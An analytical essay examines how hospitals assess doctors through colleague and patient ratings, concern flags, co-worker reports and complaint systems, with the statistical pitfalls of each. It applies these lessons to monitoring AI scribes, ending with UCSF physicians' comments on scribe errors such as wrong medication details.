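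Supervisors can be wrong about who is in difficulty, and some health problems may never show at work. Still, a hospital would use the ratings in this setting, with a few struggling doctors among many sound ones, and the colleague averages did not help identify the struggling ones.

A hospital could measure both kinds of error more directly with AI than with doctors, because it can't ask a doctor to fail on purpose. In a simulation, it could put known mistakes into some of an AI scribe's draft notes, leave others clean, and count how many nurses object to each.

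### How an average hides a lapse

Part of the trouble is arithmetic. Suppose 40 people rate a doctor on a five-point scale, and each person's score is the average of their answers. Thirty-eight of them average 4.6. The other two saw the doctor shout at a frightened patient, and they give a 1 throughout. The doctor's overall score is:

(38 × 4.6 + 2 × 1) / 40 = 4.42

If two of a doctor's 40 raters give a 1 and the rest average 4.6, the doctor's overall average is 4.42, which is still between "good" and "very good" on the GMC's scale. A doctor whom all 40 raters find pleasant but slightly less impressive could also score 4.42, and someone reading only the averages couldn't tell the two apart. The score would not fall below 3, or "satisfactory", until 18 of the 40 raters gave a 1, assuming the rest still averaged 4.6.

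Larger panels make this worse. With only ten raters, the same two 1s would lower the average to 3.88, which somebody might notice. Recruiting more raters makes the ranking of doctors more dependable, but it also dilutes a warning from the few people who saw a problem. This may partly explain the low sensitivity in Archer and McAvoy's study, since a few alarmed colleagues can't change an average much when a dozen others are satisfied.

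The alternative is to count warnings separately, as concern flags. Adding raters makes it more likely that somebody who saw a lapse will report it, but also that somebody will flag a sound doctor out of spite or by ticking the wrong box. The next table shows this trade-off for 1,000 doctors, 50 of whom are failing. It uses invented probabilities, with each rater independently having a 5% chance of flagging a failing doctor and a 1% chance of flagging a sound one.

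| Raters per doctor | Flags needed to trigger a review | Failing doctors found, out of 50 | Sound doctors reviewed, out of 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 27 | 133 |
| 15 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 40 | 1 | 44 | 314 |
| 40 | 2 | 30 | 58 |

Every row has a drawback. Acting on a single flag from 40 raters finds nearly all the failing doctors, but it also puts a third of the sound doctors under review. Waiting for two flags from 15 raters causes few false alarms but misses most of the failing doctors. The best choice depends on what a review involves. An unnecessary review may be tolerable for 133 doctors if it is a quiet conversation, but nine are too many if it means suspension.

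A false alarm about an AI scribe does less harm than one about a doctor. Checking a note that a nurse has flagged takes a reviewer a few minutes and damages nobody's career, so a hospital can investigate every flag until there are more than its reviewers can check.

### Forms that count concerns

British training schemes have used concern flags for decades. The first nationwide hospital version was Team Observation, for trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology. Wood, Wall and colleagues (2006) followed it for six years in *'Team observation'*. The designers rejected a choice between pass and fail because they thought raters would be reluctant to choose "fail". Instead, they offered two unsatisfactory options, "some deficiency" and "needs serious attention", alongside "fine" and "outstanding". The aim was to alert trainers to a possible problem, which requires less certainty from a rater than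 deciding that a trainee has failed.

Raters in one university hospital filled in 1,719 of these forms on 113 doctors. They chose "some deficiency" for 5.2% of ratings and "needs serious attention" for 0.7%. They chose "outstanding" for 38%, although the designers had worded that option so that raters would seldom choose it. Written comments were more critical than the ratings: 11% of trainees received negative comments and another 13% received mixed ones.

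Questions that look nearly redundant for most doctors can be important for identifying the few in trouble, which limits how short a form can be. A single underlying factor, roughly how well the doctor gets on with people, accounted for 76% of the variation in scores. Yet the most revealing of the four questions, about relationships with colleagues, would have identified only half of the trainees whom raters considered unsatisfactory. Three questions would have identified 94%.

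Wood and colleagues could not say how many poor performers the system missed, and they doubted that this was the main issue. They thought detecting some was enough to show trainees that behaviour counted. That is fair for a training scheme, but a hospital that relied on the form to protect patients would need to know how many poor performers it missed.

The same team later developed the Team Assessment of Behaviour (TAB), the form that UK foundation doctors must now pass. Raters judge four domains: the doctor's professional relationship with patients, verbal communication, teamwork and accessibility. They mark each one "no concern", "some concern" or "major concern", and explain any concern in writing. There is only one passing grade, so a generous rater can't offset somebody else's concern with extra praise. The form doesn't cover clinical skill, so a courteous doctor who makes poor diagnoses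 can pass every domain.

*Development and reliability testing of TAB a form for 360° assessment* (Whitehouse, Hassell and colleagues, 2005) described the form as reliable and practical after a pilot with 30 doctors. *360 degree assessment (multisource feedback) of UK trainee doctors* (Hassell, Bullock and Wall, 2007) reported a larger field test, with 1,378 assessments of 171 trainees in four West Midlands hospitals and a median of eight for each trainee. Of the trainees, 64% received only "no concern" ratings, 21% received one rating of "some concern", and 15% received more than one concern rating. The trainees had volunteered, and it is hard to believe that more than a third of them were failing, so a single concern is better treated as a reason to ask questions than as a finding of failure.

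Only 23% of the educational supervisors learned something new about their trainees from the form. Pant, Nesargikar and Cocker (2009), in *Team Assessment Behaviour (TAB) as an assessment tool*, count this against it, and also point out that its developers had not compared its results with another instrument's. The low figure may not be a fault, though, because a supervisor who works closely with a trainee should already know most of what colleagues think. The forms were also worth filling in if even a few of the surprises concerned serious problems, but the published figure doesn't distinguish surprising concerns from surprising praise.

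Figures from Malta, which uses the same form, suggest that the flags are not just noise. *An analysis of multisource feedback within the foundation programme* (Ellul, Moore and colleagues, 2012) covers 1,868 forms on 83 doctors. About 40 forms, or 2%, raised any concern. If those 40 had been spread at random, they would have involved about 32 doctors, but they involved only 18, so several colleagues apparently had concerns about the same doctors. This clustering is encouraging but doesn't prove there was a real problem, because colleagues may have talked to each other first, or one colleague may have filled in two forms on the same doctor.

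Maltese raters also raised concerns much less often than the West Midlands raters had. In the West Midlands field test, 36% of the 171 trainees received a concern, so more than 4% of the 1,378 forms must have contained one. The Maltese doctors were required to take part by their programme, while the West Midlands trainees had volunteered for a trial. Raters may hold back when a concern could affect a doctor's progress, though the two groups also differed in other ways.

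### Who raises concerns

Whether a concern is recorded also depends on who the rater is. Bullock and colleagues analysed assessments of 226 junior doctors by 1,928 raters in the West Midlands in 2003 and 2005. Consultants (the most senior hospital doctors) and ward sisters (senior nurses) were more likely than others to record a concern. Fellow trainees were about four times less likely to do so, and administrators and managers about three times. *The role of feedback in improving the effectiveness of workplace based assessments*, a systematic review, describes these raters as becoming more critical with seniority. Ellul and colleagues also found that senior doctors raised concerns more often than foundation doctors or nurses did. *Assuring validity of multisource feedback in a national programme* reports that on the SPRAT questionnaire, which has no concern flags, consultants gave paediatric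 trainees lower scores and junior doctors gave them higher ones.

Senior staff might flag more because they recognise poor practice, feel safer reporting it, or are harsher. None of these studies had an independent check on which doctors deserved a flag, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. Whatever the reason, the choice of raters can greatly change the result. If each senior rater has an 8% chance of flagging a particular struggling doctor and each fellow trainee has a 2% chance, ten senior raters have a 57% chance of producing at least one flag, while ten fellow trainees have an 18% chance. A struggling trainee could therefore avoid a flag by choosing friends from the same year as raters.

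The TAB rules are meant to prevent this. Health Education England, which oversaw medical training in England, specified that the trainee should approach 15 people to form a panel. The panel must include at least two consultants or trained GPs, another doctor who is past the foundation years, two senior nurses and two other team members such as therapists or ward clerks. No more than two may be fellow foundation doctors.

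*Team assessment of behaviour* (Whitehouse, Higginbotham and colleagues, 2015) audited three years of submissions in the West Midlands, where the form was invented. In 2010, many were invalid because trainees had broken the rules by choosing the wrong mix of raters or too few of them. Doctors were therefore passing an assessment that could have missed their problems. The region then started checking each panel before signing it off. Valid submissions rose greatly in 2011, and part of the improvement lasted into 2012.

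Following up a flag also requires knowing who raised it. Health Education England's *Team Assessment of Behaviour (TAB)* explains that trainees can't see who gave which rating, but supervisors and administrators can, and must not tell them. A supervisor can then ask the nurse who ticked "major concern" what happened, but a nurse who distrusts the supervisor may tick "no concern" instead. A hospital collecting flags on an AI scribe would face the same tradeoff, because a flag that can't be traced to a particular note is hard to investigate.

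### Surgeons' ratings and malpractice claims

All this evidence compares ratings with somebody's opinion of the doctor, whether an employer's, a supervisor's or an assessor's. A study of surgeons in Boston compared their 360-degree reviews with malpractice claims, which are made outside the hospital. Janaka Lagoo, a doctor who did the research at the health systems centre Ariadne Labs, describes the study in CRICO's *Surgeons Behaving Badly and What that Means for Malpractice and Patient Care*. CRICO insured surgeons at all four of the academic departments involved, so one set of records covered them all.

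Of 385 surgeons who had a review in 2012 or 2013, the researchers could match 264 to their claims histories. Just under half of these had faced at least one claim, and at least one had faced eight. Surgeons were less likely to have been sued if colleagues described them as open to feedback and respectful to the whole team, and more likely if colleagues said they snapped at people when frustrated or talked down to them. On several of the 23 questions analysed, surgeons who scored in the bottom tenth were more likely to have faced at least one claim.

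This is the best sign that colleagues' ratings pick up something that matters to patients, but it doesn't show that the ratings predict lawsuits. The claims ran from 2000 to 2015, and most of that period came before the reviews. Colleagues may have known about a lawsuit and marked the surgeon down for it, or being sued may have made some surgeons bad-tempered. The researchers had no personal details apart from subspecialty, so they couldn't allow for years in practice, and surgeons who have practised longer have had more time to be sued. They also didn't know how the claims ended. Patients sue over bad outcomes that were nobody's fault, and they may be quicker to sue a surgeon who was rude to them, in which case the ratings and the lawsuits both reflect rudeness.

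Singling out the surgeons rated in the bottom tenth on a given question would also miss most of those who had faced a claim. A tenth of the 264 surgeons is about 26, while about 127 had faced a claim, so even if all 26 had been sued, they would make up only 20% of those with a claim. A stronger test would collect the ratings first, count only later claims, and have surgeons who don't know the ratings judge whether the care was at fault.

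## Who chooses the raters and what sways their scores

A doctor's average score depends on who fills in the forms as well as on how good the doctor is. In the largest study of this, *Factors associated with variability in the assessment of UK doctors’ professionalism*, Campbell, Roberts and colleagues (2011) looked for characteristics of doctors and raters that predicted the average scores of the 1,065 doctors in the GMC's trial of its questionnaires. All the doctors were volunteers, and more than half of those invited had declined or not replied.

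### Generous scores and small differences

Patients rated doctors 4.80 out of 5 on average, and the standard deviation of doctors' averages was only 0.12. Colleagues rated them 4.63 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.19. The lowest patient average for any doctor was 3.96, just below "good".

Most of these volunteers may have been good doctors, but raters also have reasons to score generously. Pulse's *Fears over revalidation feedback* reported on a GMC-sponsored study which suggested that GPs would become more "guarded" once their comments counted towards a colleague's licence, partly because they feared damaging working relationships. In *Remote assessment via video evaluation (RAVVE)*, doctors who watched videos of colleagues with patients chose "below average" in only three of 1,003 ratings. Raters who finished faster tended to give higher scores, perhaps because praise takes less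 thought than criticism.

If all raters were equally generous, the order of the doctors would stay the same. But when nearly all the scores fall within a few tenths of a point, any other influence on them has a large effect on the ranking. A bias of 0.12 points is one standard deviation of patient scores. If the scores followed a bell curve, lowering a score by that much would move a doctor from the middle of the ranking to below about five-sixths of the others.

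The next table gives the main influences that Campbell and colleagues found, each after allowing for the rest.

| Characteristic | Change in patient score | Change in colleague score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in South Asia rather than the UK | −0.077 | no clear difference |
| Trained elsewhere in the European Economic Area | no clear difference | −0.089 |
| Trained in any other region | −0.056 | −0.058 |
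| Psychiatrist rather than GP | −0.123 | no clear difference |
| Locum (temporary) rather than permanent | no clear difference | −0.093 |
| 10 percentage points more white patients | +0.015 | not tested |
| 10 points more patients who call the visit very important | +0.018 | not tested |
| 10 points more patients seeing their usual doctor | +0.010 | not tested |
| 10 points more colleagues in daily or weekly contact | not tested | +0.014 |
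| Variation explained by the whole model | 21.0% | 16.7% |

### Colleagues whom the doctor picks

Brown, Drury and colleagues (2014), in *An Investigation into the use of multi-source feedback (MSF)*, asked specialist trainees to give the mini-PAT to both a colleague of their choice and their clinical supervisor. In 40 pairs of forms, the chosen colleagues gave significantly higher marks for clinical care, teaching, relationships with patients and overall impression, among other things. Favouritism would explain this, but so would the supervisors' seniority, since senior staff tend to mark lower anyway. A rater's role can produce such a gap without favouritism. In a 2026 study of emergency teams, *Translation, cross-cultural adaptation, and psychometric validation of the Team Emergency Assessment Measure*, trainees gave their peers higher scores than the instructors did, mainly because the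 cardiologists among the instructors were stricter.

Archer and McAvoy's figure rose from 28% to 50% when they counted only the referring body's raters, and this rise is just as hard to interpret. Salmon and Pugsley cite several studies in which letting doctors choose their raters did not necessarily bias the result, but *Assuring validity of multisource feedback in a national programme* concludes that unregulated self-selection "needs to end".

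These findings may be compatible. Doctors in trouble have a strong reason to avoid critical raters, while other doctors might name much the same people as anyone else would choose for them. A study of ordinary volunteers could then find little bias even though self-selection fails for doctors in trouble, where it matters most.

### How well raters know the doctor

Colleagues who frequently see a doctor give higher scores. Based on the figures in the table, a doctor whose colleagues are all in daily or weekly contact would score about 0.10 higher (half a standard deviation) than one with only 30% in such frequent contact.

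*Multisource feedback in evaluating the performance of doctors* (Wright, Richards and colleagues, 2012) analysed the same trial rater by rater. Colleagues who saw the doctor less than monthly had about a third of the odds of rating clinical knowledge "good" or better, compared with those who saw the doctor most days. Frequency of contact made no detectable difference to ratings of how effectively the doctor worked with colleagues, where friendship ought to matter most. This suggests that the gap in clinical knowledge ratings may come from how much raters have seen rather than from friendship. Colleagues who rarely see the doctor may choose "satisfactory" because they have seen too little to justify more. If so, their lower scores are no more accurate than those of close colleagues.

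Managers and administrative staff were presumably the least able to judge clinical knowledge, but their odds of rating it "good" or better were about three times those of doctors. The mix of professions among a doctor's raters did not predict the doctor's average score, probably because the trial asked every doctor to nominate equal numbers of medical and non-medical colleagues.

Overeem and colleagues found that in the Dutch hospitals, how long a peer had worked with a doctor had no detectable effect on the score. But peers from the doctor's own specialist group scored the doctor 0.153 points higher on the nine-point scale than other peers did. That is about 0.6 of the standard deviation of real differences between doctors, so a doctor who nominated only group members would gain a considerable advantage.

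### The mix of patients

Two equally good doctors can get different scores because they see different patients. If 90% of one doctor's patients are seeing their usual doctor and 30% of the other's are, the doctors' scores would differ by 0.06, or half a standard deviation, according to the table. Some of this difference may reflect the benefits of continuity. But patients who dislike a doctor tend to go elsewhere, so those who stay are a favourable sample.

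Few patients would call a locum their usual doctor, which probably also explains why locums' patient scores were lower before adjustment but not clearly lower afterwards. Campbell wrote *Clarifying our revalidation survey study* to correct the claim, in an editorial in the GPs' magazine Pulse, that patients marked locums down.

The effect of patients' ethnicity is harder to interpret. Doctors with fewer white patients scored lower, and adjusting their scores upwards would be fair if the other patients judged the same care more harshly. Burt, Abel and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding negative feedback from South Asian patients*, tested this by showing 564 Pakistani and 564 white British adults in England three videos each of actors playing a GP and a patient. Pakistani viewers rated the same consultations 9.8 points higher out of 100 than white British viewers did. The gap was widest for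 poor communication, reaching 28 points among people over 75.

In England's national patient survey, Pakistani patients give lower scores than white British patients. But when people watched acted consultations, Pakistani viewers gave much higher scores than white British viewers, so Burt and colleagues think the low survey scores reflect worse communication. Watching actors with an interviewer present differs from rating one's own doctor on a postal form, but such a large reversal still supports their explanation. If they are right, adjusting for ethnicity could raise the score of a doctor who explains things badly to Asian patients. Showing each group's scores separately would be better, although a single doctor may have too few forms from some groups. In the GMC trial, an average of 95% of a doctor's raters were white, so only about two forms in 35 would come from all other groups combined.

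### The doctor's gender and ethnicity

In the GMC trial, a doctor's age, sex and ethnic group did not independently predict scores from patients or colleagues. Ethnicity came close to predicting colleagues' scores, which were 0.075 lower for Asian doctors than for white doctors. The model adjusted for where doctors trained, which overlaps with ethnicity, and this could have hidden part of ethnicity's effect.

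American studies since 2020 offer mixed evidence on whether patients rate doctors more highly when they share a race or gender. Takeshita, Wang and colleagues analysed 117,589 surveys from a Philadelphia health system in *Association of Racial/Ethnic and Gender Concordance Between Patients and Physicians* (2020). Doctors received the top score from 87.6% of patients of their own race or ethnicity and 82.1% of other patients. Other differences between the patients explained much of that gap, but after adjustment the odds of a top score were still 12% lower when race or ethnicity differed. Sharing a gender made no difference. *Representation Matters*, a 2026 study of ear, nose and throat patients, found higher satisfaction on four of seven questions when patient and doctor shared a gender, but its estimates were much less precise.

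Surveys like these can't show whether some doctors score higher because of prejudice or because they communicate better. Proving bias requires showing that patients rate doctors differently for the same care, as *Emergency Physician Perspectives on the Use of Patient Experience Surveys* notes. *Effect of Physician Gender and Race on Simulated Patients’ Ratings* (Solnick, Peyton and colleagues, 2020) tested for such bias in a randomised experiment. The 3,215 participants imagined an emergency visit and saw a diagnosis beside a photograph of a Black or white, male or female doctor. An online symptom checker disagreed with the diagnosis, which gave participants a reason to doubt the doctor. Ratings did not differ detectably by the doctor's race or gender, and the results are consistent with a penalty of at most about 0.07 standard deviations compared with a white man.

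A photograph doesn't show how a doctor talks to patients, who may judge the same manner differently in a woman. *Physician Gender and Patient Perceptions of Interpersonal and Technical Skills* (Madanay, Bundorf and Ubel, 2025) used a language model to classify 345,053 online reviews. When reviewers criticised a primary care doctor's manner, female doctors had 38% lower odds than male doctors of getting four or five stars. When they criticised technical skill, the odds were 40% lower for women in primary care and 33% lower for women surgeons. The classification didn't record how serious each complaint was, so complaints about women and men may have differed in severity. People who post reviews also differ from those who answer a hospital's survey. Together, the studies suggest that a doctor's appearance alone matters little, but they can't rule out that patients judge women more harshly when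 something goes wrong.

### Why the Dutch study found only 2%

Overeem and colleagues reported that characteristics of this kind explained only 2% of the variation in peers' ratings and 3% in patients'. These figures aren't directly comparable with the British 16.7% and 21.0%. The Dutch researchers modelled individual ratings, which vary mostly because raters disagree about the same doctor. Campbell and colleagues modelled doctors' averages, in which much of that disagreement cancels out. A bias that affects all of a doctor's ratings doesn't cancel out, so it makes up a larger share of the variation in averages.

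The British reliability figures allow a rough conversion of Campbell's results from doctors' average scores to single ratings. About 6.4% of the variation in single patients' ratings comes from the doctor and 93.6% from everything else. Averaging 35 patients' ratings reduces the 93.6 to 2.7, which leaves a total of 9.1. Campbell's model explained 21.0% of that total, or 1.9% of the original variation. The same calculation converts the 16.7% for colleagues to about 3%.

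So the two countries' results nearly match when put on the same basis. Converting the other way, the Dutch 2% for peers could be up to 8% of the variation in doctors' average scores, and the 3% for patients up to 21%. These are upper limits because some influences in the Dutch study, such as the patient's age, vary mostly among patients of the same doctor. The Dutch researchers also didn't test place of training, ethnicity or whether patients were seeing their usual doctor, so the match is partly luck.

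Anyone judging a doctor uses the average score, so the larger percentages are the relevant ones. More raters would increase them further. With unlimited patients per doctor, the British 21% would rise to about 30%. Not all of that 30% would be bias, because psychiatrists or doctors who trained abroad may really communicate differently.

### What the remedies can correct

| Remedy | What it can correct | What it leaves |
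|---|---|---|
| Someone else picks the colleagues | The doctor's choice of friends | General leniency, and any motives of the person picking |
| Consecutive patients | The choice of satisfied patients | Differences between clinics, and patients who don't reply |
| Adjustment, or comparison within a specialty | Differences in characteristics that the survey records | Unrecorded differences; it may also hide worse care |
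| Formative use (to help the doctor improve, without a pass or fail) | The harm from an unfair score, and perhaps some leniency | The bias in the score |

Consecutive sampling relies on the person handing out the forms to give one to every patient in turn. In the GMC trial, doctors handed out the forms, with administrative help where available, and could skip an angry patient. The Philadelphia health system avoided this problem by sending surveys to nearly all its outpatients, but only 19.9% replied.

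Having a supervisor pick the colleagues also has drawbacks. *User reception of a simple online multisource feedback tool for residents* warns that it could sharply increase work and bring in less informative feedback from remote colleagues. Choosing raters at random from everyone who regularly works with the doctor would avoid both favouritism and raters who hardly know the doctor.

Given these biases, Campbell and colleagues recommended using the ratings largely to help doctors improve for the first two or three years, and Wright and colleagues advised against using them in isolation to decide whether a doctor is fit to practise. A hospital would find it harder to be this cautious with an AI, because it eventually has to decide whether to renew the contract.

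### When a vendor or an AI lead picks the raters

A vendor that chooses which customers to survey is in much the same position as a doctor who names colleagues as raters, with a sale at stake. A hospital's AI lead who argued for the purchase also has a reason to choose satisfied users, while one who wants to drop the product could choose critics. Suppose 60 clinicians use an AI scribe, and 40 would rate it 4.5 out of 5 while 20 would rate it 2.5. The average across all 60 is 3.8, but a vendor could choose 15 raters who would all give it 4.5. If the 15 were drawn at random, the chance of missing all 20 unhappy users would be less than one in 1,000.

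Choosing raters for their familiarity with the scribe can skew its scores too. Daily users know it best, but they also include the people who liked it enough to keep using it. A survey of current users leaves out clinicians who gave up after a fortnight, who may have the most to report, just as a survey of a doctor's regular patients leaves out those who went elsewhere. Managers may rate a scribe's accuracy as generously as they rated doctors' clinical knowledge. Sympathy should influence ratings of software less than ratings of a colleague.

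The mix of patients can affect ratings of AI too. An AI scribe will probably get better ratings in a quiet clinic than in a noisy emergency department, so a fair comparison of products has to adjust for the setting. But if the scribe mishears some accents more often than others, adjusting for patients' accents would be a mistake because it would hide the fault.

The question of who chose the raters also applies to expert panels. *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*, a 2024 study of medical language models, used 11 of the physicians who had rated answers in earlier work, along with equity experts and consumers. Further details of the physicians' identities and training were unavailable because of how they were recruited. Readers therefore can't check whether a different mix of physicians would have scored the answers differently, though the missing details don't show that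 the panel was biased.

Hospitals have one advantage with software because usage logs can list everyone who has ever opened it. Someone with no stake in the contract could draw raters at random from that list, including people who have stopped using it.

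## Reports filed when something goes wrong

Event reports suit rare failures better than surveys do. A survey collects opinions from a chosen group at a time that suits the organiser, whereas anyone who has just seen something go wrong can file an event report with the hospital. A survey of a few dozen people can easily miss an AI scribe's occasional garbled note, but an event-reporting system lets anyone who reads such a note report it.

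The drawback of these reports is that the hospital doesn't know how many people could have reported something and didn't. If 35 people fill in a feedback form and two raise a concern, the rate is two in 35. But two reports about an AI scribe could cover its only faults all year or just two out of 200.

### How Vanderbilt counts reports about doctors

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville runs one system for reports from co-workers and another for patients' complaints. *Using Coworker Observations to Promote Accountability for Disrespectful and Unsafe Behaviors* (Webb, Dmochowski and colleagues, 2016) describes the co-worker system. A nurse who sees a surgeon refuse to change gown and gloves at the required point in an operation, for example, can file a report online or telephone a risk manager. A risk manager reads every report within two hours and refers any allegation of unlawful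 or egregious conduct to the officials who investigate it. Coders then sort the report by type and look up earlier reports about the surgeon.

After a first or second report, a trained colleague discusses it privately with the surgeon, normally within five working days. Nobody investigates beforehand whether the report is true. The colleague explains how the behaviour looked to a co-worker and asks the surgeon to think about it. A third report within three years leads to an "awareness" meeting, where the department chair or a delegate shows the surgeon how their number of reports compares with other physicians'. Further reports can lead to a written plan and eventually to discipline.

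Between 2012 and 2014, co-workers filed 344 reports about the centre's 1,352 physicians. About 85% of the physicians had none, while 34 had three or more and accounted for 42% of the reports. If the reports had been distributed at random, only about three physicians would have had that many, so chance does not explain most of the 34. The cause may have been their behaviour, or partly their work, since a surgeon with a large team has more colleagues who could report them than a doctor who sees patients alone.

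Of the first 17 physicians with a full year of follow-up after an awareness meeting, 12 had no further reports. Webb and colleagues take this as a sign that most doctors correct themselves, but they had no comparison group. A doctor with three reports in three years averages one a year. If reports arrived at random at that rate, 37% of such doctors would have no reports in a given year even without a meeting. The share would be higher if some had reached three reports through bad luck.

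The system has since spread to 193 hospitals and practice sites. *Physician Specialty Differences in Unprofessional Behaviors Observed and Reported by Coworkers* (Cooper, Hickson and colleagues, 2024) covers 35,120 physicians at those sites from 2018 to 2022. Over that time, 9.1% received at least one report and 1.0% had a pattern of reports. The programme now identifies these patterns with a proprietary formula that gives more weight to recent and severe reports. Vanderbilt Health's *Peer feedback prompts professionalism among nurses* (January 2025) describes a pilot at several sites that extended the system to reports about nurses.

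Most of the reports concern manners. In the national data, 7.2% of physicians received a report about communication and 1.8% received one about medical care. *Co-worker unprofessional behaviour and patient safety risks* describes a random sample of 120 earlier Vanderbilt reports. Nurses had filed 70% of them, and 60% described disrespectful or offensive communication. A surgeon who is polite but has poor technique could therefore go a long time without a report.

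The patient system uses unsolicited complaints to hospitals. According to *Trainee Physician Milestone Ratings and Patient Complaints in Early Posttraining Practice*, coders assign each complaint to one or more of 34 categories, and a doctor's score usually covers the last four years, again weighted by recency and severity. *Unsolicited Patient Complaints and Industry Payments for US Physicians* used these scores for nearly 72,000 doctors. *Risk identification and prediction of complaints and misconduct against health practitioners* describes PRONE, a similar tool built by Australian researchers, which predicts further complaints from a doctor's specialty, gender, number of past complaints and time since the last one. Predicting another complaint is easier than predicting harm, because whatever draws complaints to a doctor, fair or unfair, will probably keep drawing them.

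### Complications among the surgeons' patients

The best evidence that co-worker reports are connected with harm comes from Vanderbilt and Stanford. *Association of Coworker Reports About Unprofessional Behavior by Surgeons With Surgical Complications* (Cooper, Spain and colleagues, 2019) covers 13,653 patients operated on by 202 surgeons between 2012 and 2016. For each patient, Cooper and colleagues counted the reports co-workers had filed about the surgeon in the 36 months before the operation, then checked whether the patient had a complication, such as an infected wound or pneumonia, within 30 days after it.

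| Reports about the surgeon | Patients | Share with a complication | Excess over surgeons with no reports, unadjusted | Excess after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,916 | 10.7% | – | – |
| 1–3 | 2,650 | 12.6% | 18.1% | 14.3% |
| 4 or more | 2,087 | 14.1% | 31.7% | 11.9% |

Accounts of this study differ on the size of the effect, probably because the paper gives two sets of percentages. It presents 18.1% and 31.7% as differences in "estimated risk" from its statistical model, which makes them sound adjusted, but they exactly match the differences between the raw complication rates. In a model of this type, each group's average predicted risk always equals its actual rate, so these figures still include any differences in how ill the patients were. The adjusted figures, 14.3% and 11.9%, are the ones to quote.

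For surgeons with four or more reports, an 11.9% increase on a rate of 10.7% is about 13 extra complications per 1,000 operations. The evidence for even this increase is borderline. The overall association had a p-value of 0.05. When the researchers also adjusted for surgeons' years of experience, the odds ratio for the highest group was 1.14, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.98 to 1.32, which includes 1 (no difference). After adjustment, surgeons with many reports did no worse than those with a few, although a steady rise would be expected if bad behaviour caused complications. Deaths, repeat operations and readmissions did not differ significantly between the groups.

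Still, the order of events fits a causal link, because the reports came before the operations, whereas most of the period covered by the malpractice claims against Boston surgeons came before their reviews. There is also a plausible mechanism, since a nurse whom a surgeon has shouted at may hesitate to mention a falling blood pressure. Cooper and colleagues cite a randomised simulation by Riskin and colleagues in which neonatal teams diagnosed and treated a baby less well after exposure to a rude consultant.

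The main alternative explanation is that some surgeons take on harder cases, which could cause both short tempers and complications. Patients of the most-reported surgeons were more often seriously ill before the operation, had more contaminated wounds and spent longer in surgery. The model adjusted for these differences but not for the number or full mix of operations each surgeon did. It also used the patient as its unit of analysis, although each surgeon contributed about 68 patients on average. If patients of the same surgeon tend to have similar outcomes, the published intervals are too narrow.

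Patients' complaints about surgeons are also associated with complications. In *Use of Unsolicited Patient Observations to Identify Surgeons With Increased Risk*, Cooper, Guillamondegui and colleagues (2017) compared complaints from the previous 24 months with the outcomes of 32,125 patients at seven academic centres. The adjusted complication rate was 13.9% higher for surgeons in the top quarter for complaints than for those in the bottom quarter. The paper's odds ratio of 1.0063 looks far smaller because it is for a one-unit increase on the complaint measure. A ten-unit increase corresponds to about 6.5% higher odds of a complication.

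A hospital can reasonably use associations like these to decide which surgeons to talk to first. It can't conclude from them that a surgeon with many reports is causing complications, or that a surgeon with none is safe. In the 2019 study, 60% of the complications happened to patients whose surgeons had no reports. Many of those complications were probably nobody's fault, but a hospital that looked only at the reported surgeons would never examine them.

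Vanderbilt's centre funded both studies and employs many of the researchers. *Evaluation of a culture change program to reduce unprofessional behaviours*, from Australia, calls Vanderbilt's programme the most widely adopted of its kind and notes that few large programmes to change hospital culture have been robustly evaluated.

### Events that nobody reports

Staff report only a small part of what goes wrong. *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk‐assessment methods for patient safety* describes a comparison in 211 operations. Trained observers in the room recorded 65 departures from expected care per 100 operations, while handwritten reporting cards recorded seven and the hospital's electronic system recorded one. The observers probably noted many trivial things that a busy nurse would not report, so the gap for serious events may be smaller.

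The number of reports a hospital should expect is:

reports = N × f × p

where N is the number of encounters, f is the share with a fault and p is the chance that somebody reports a fault when there is one. Hospitals can find N. *Unsolicited Patient Complaints Following the 21st Century Cures Act Information-Blocking Rule* does this for complaints, counting them per 1,000 encounters. This allows a busy month to be compared with a quiet one, but it leaves f and p tangled together. Twice as many reports per 1,000 encounters could mean twice as many faults or twice as much willingness to report them.

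In 2011, leaders at Vanderbilt began routinely passing reports on to the doctors concerned, and the number of reports per month then rose. Webb and colleagues suggest that staff had gained confidence that speaking up was safe and would lead to action. That seems more likely than a sudden worsening in doctors' behavior, but the counts alone can't prove it. Fear makes staff less likely to report. Vanderbilt forbids retaliation against people who report, but its managers still had to deal with two cases.

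### Comments on an AI scribe

Hospitals have begun to collect similar reports about AI. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines comments that physicians at the University of California, San Francisco typed into an AI scribe's app about particular notes. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 physicians used the scribe in 50,123 encounters. They left written comments on 467 encounters, or 0.93%. Only 55 physicians wrote any comments, and one wrote 151.

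The researchers used software to represent each comment's meaning as a set of numbers and group comments with similar numbers. They set aside 77 comments in groups unrelated to safety, such as one-word praise, and regrouped the remaining 390. Medication errors made up 18.5% of the 390, including wrong drug names, wrong doses and vague instructions for tapering a drug. Another 15.1% were mostly about discussions that the scribe had left out or summarised badly, such as a conversation about the risks of surgery. A further 9.5% were mainly about the scribe confusing who said what or who was in the room.

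A further 17.2% concerned sleep medicine. This group seems to reflect a single sleep specialist who commented often, sometimes to complain that the note lacked a sleep centre's phone number. The researchers tried keeping at most ten comments per physician, but the sleep group remained. Ten comments from one person about the same narrow subject still resemble each other more than they resemble anyone else's. Counting how many different people raise a problem would work better, but if only one specialist uses the scribe for sleep medicine, nobody else can confirm the complaint, and someone has to check the notes.

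The 72 comments about medication amount to one for every 696 encounters. This rate is nearly useless as an estimate of how often the scribe gets medication wrong, because physicians can correct a note without telling anyone. The next table shows how much the estimate depends on the share of errors they report. The two middle rows use the reporting rates from the 211 operations. The last row uses an estimate by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it receives reports of only 0.5% of incidents with medical devices, cited in *The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence* (Morrell, Shachar and Weiss, 2022).

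| Assumed share of errors that physicians report | Implied medication errors | Share of encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 72 | 0.14% |
| 10.8% (as with handwritten cards) | about 670 | 1.3% |
| 1.5% (as with the electronic system) | about 4,700 | 9.3% |
| 0.5% (as with medical devices) | 14,400 | 29% |

None of these rates comes from AI scribes, and some of the 72 comments ask for more detail instead of describing an error. But the comments do show that medication errors happen in ordinary use and what they look like, so reviewers can use them to decide where to search. Dai, Huang and colleagues likewise treat the comments as signals that problems exist and make no claim about how common those problems are.

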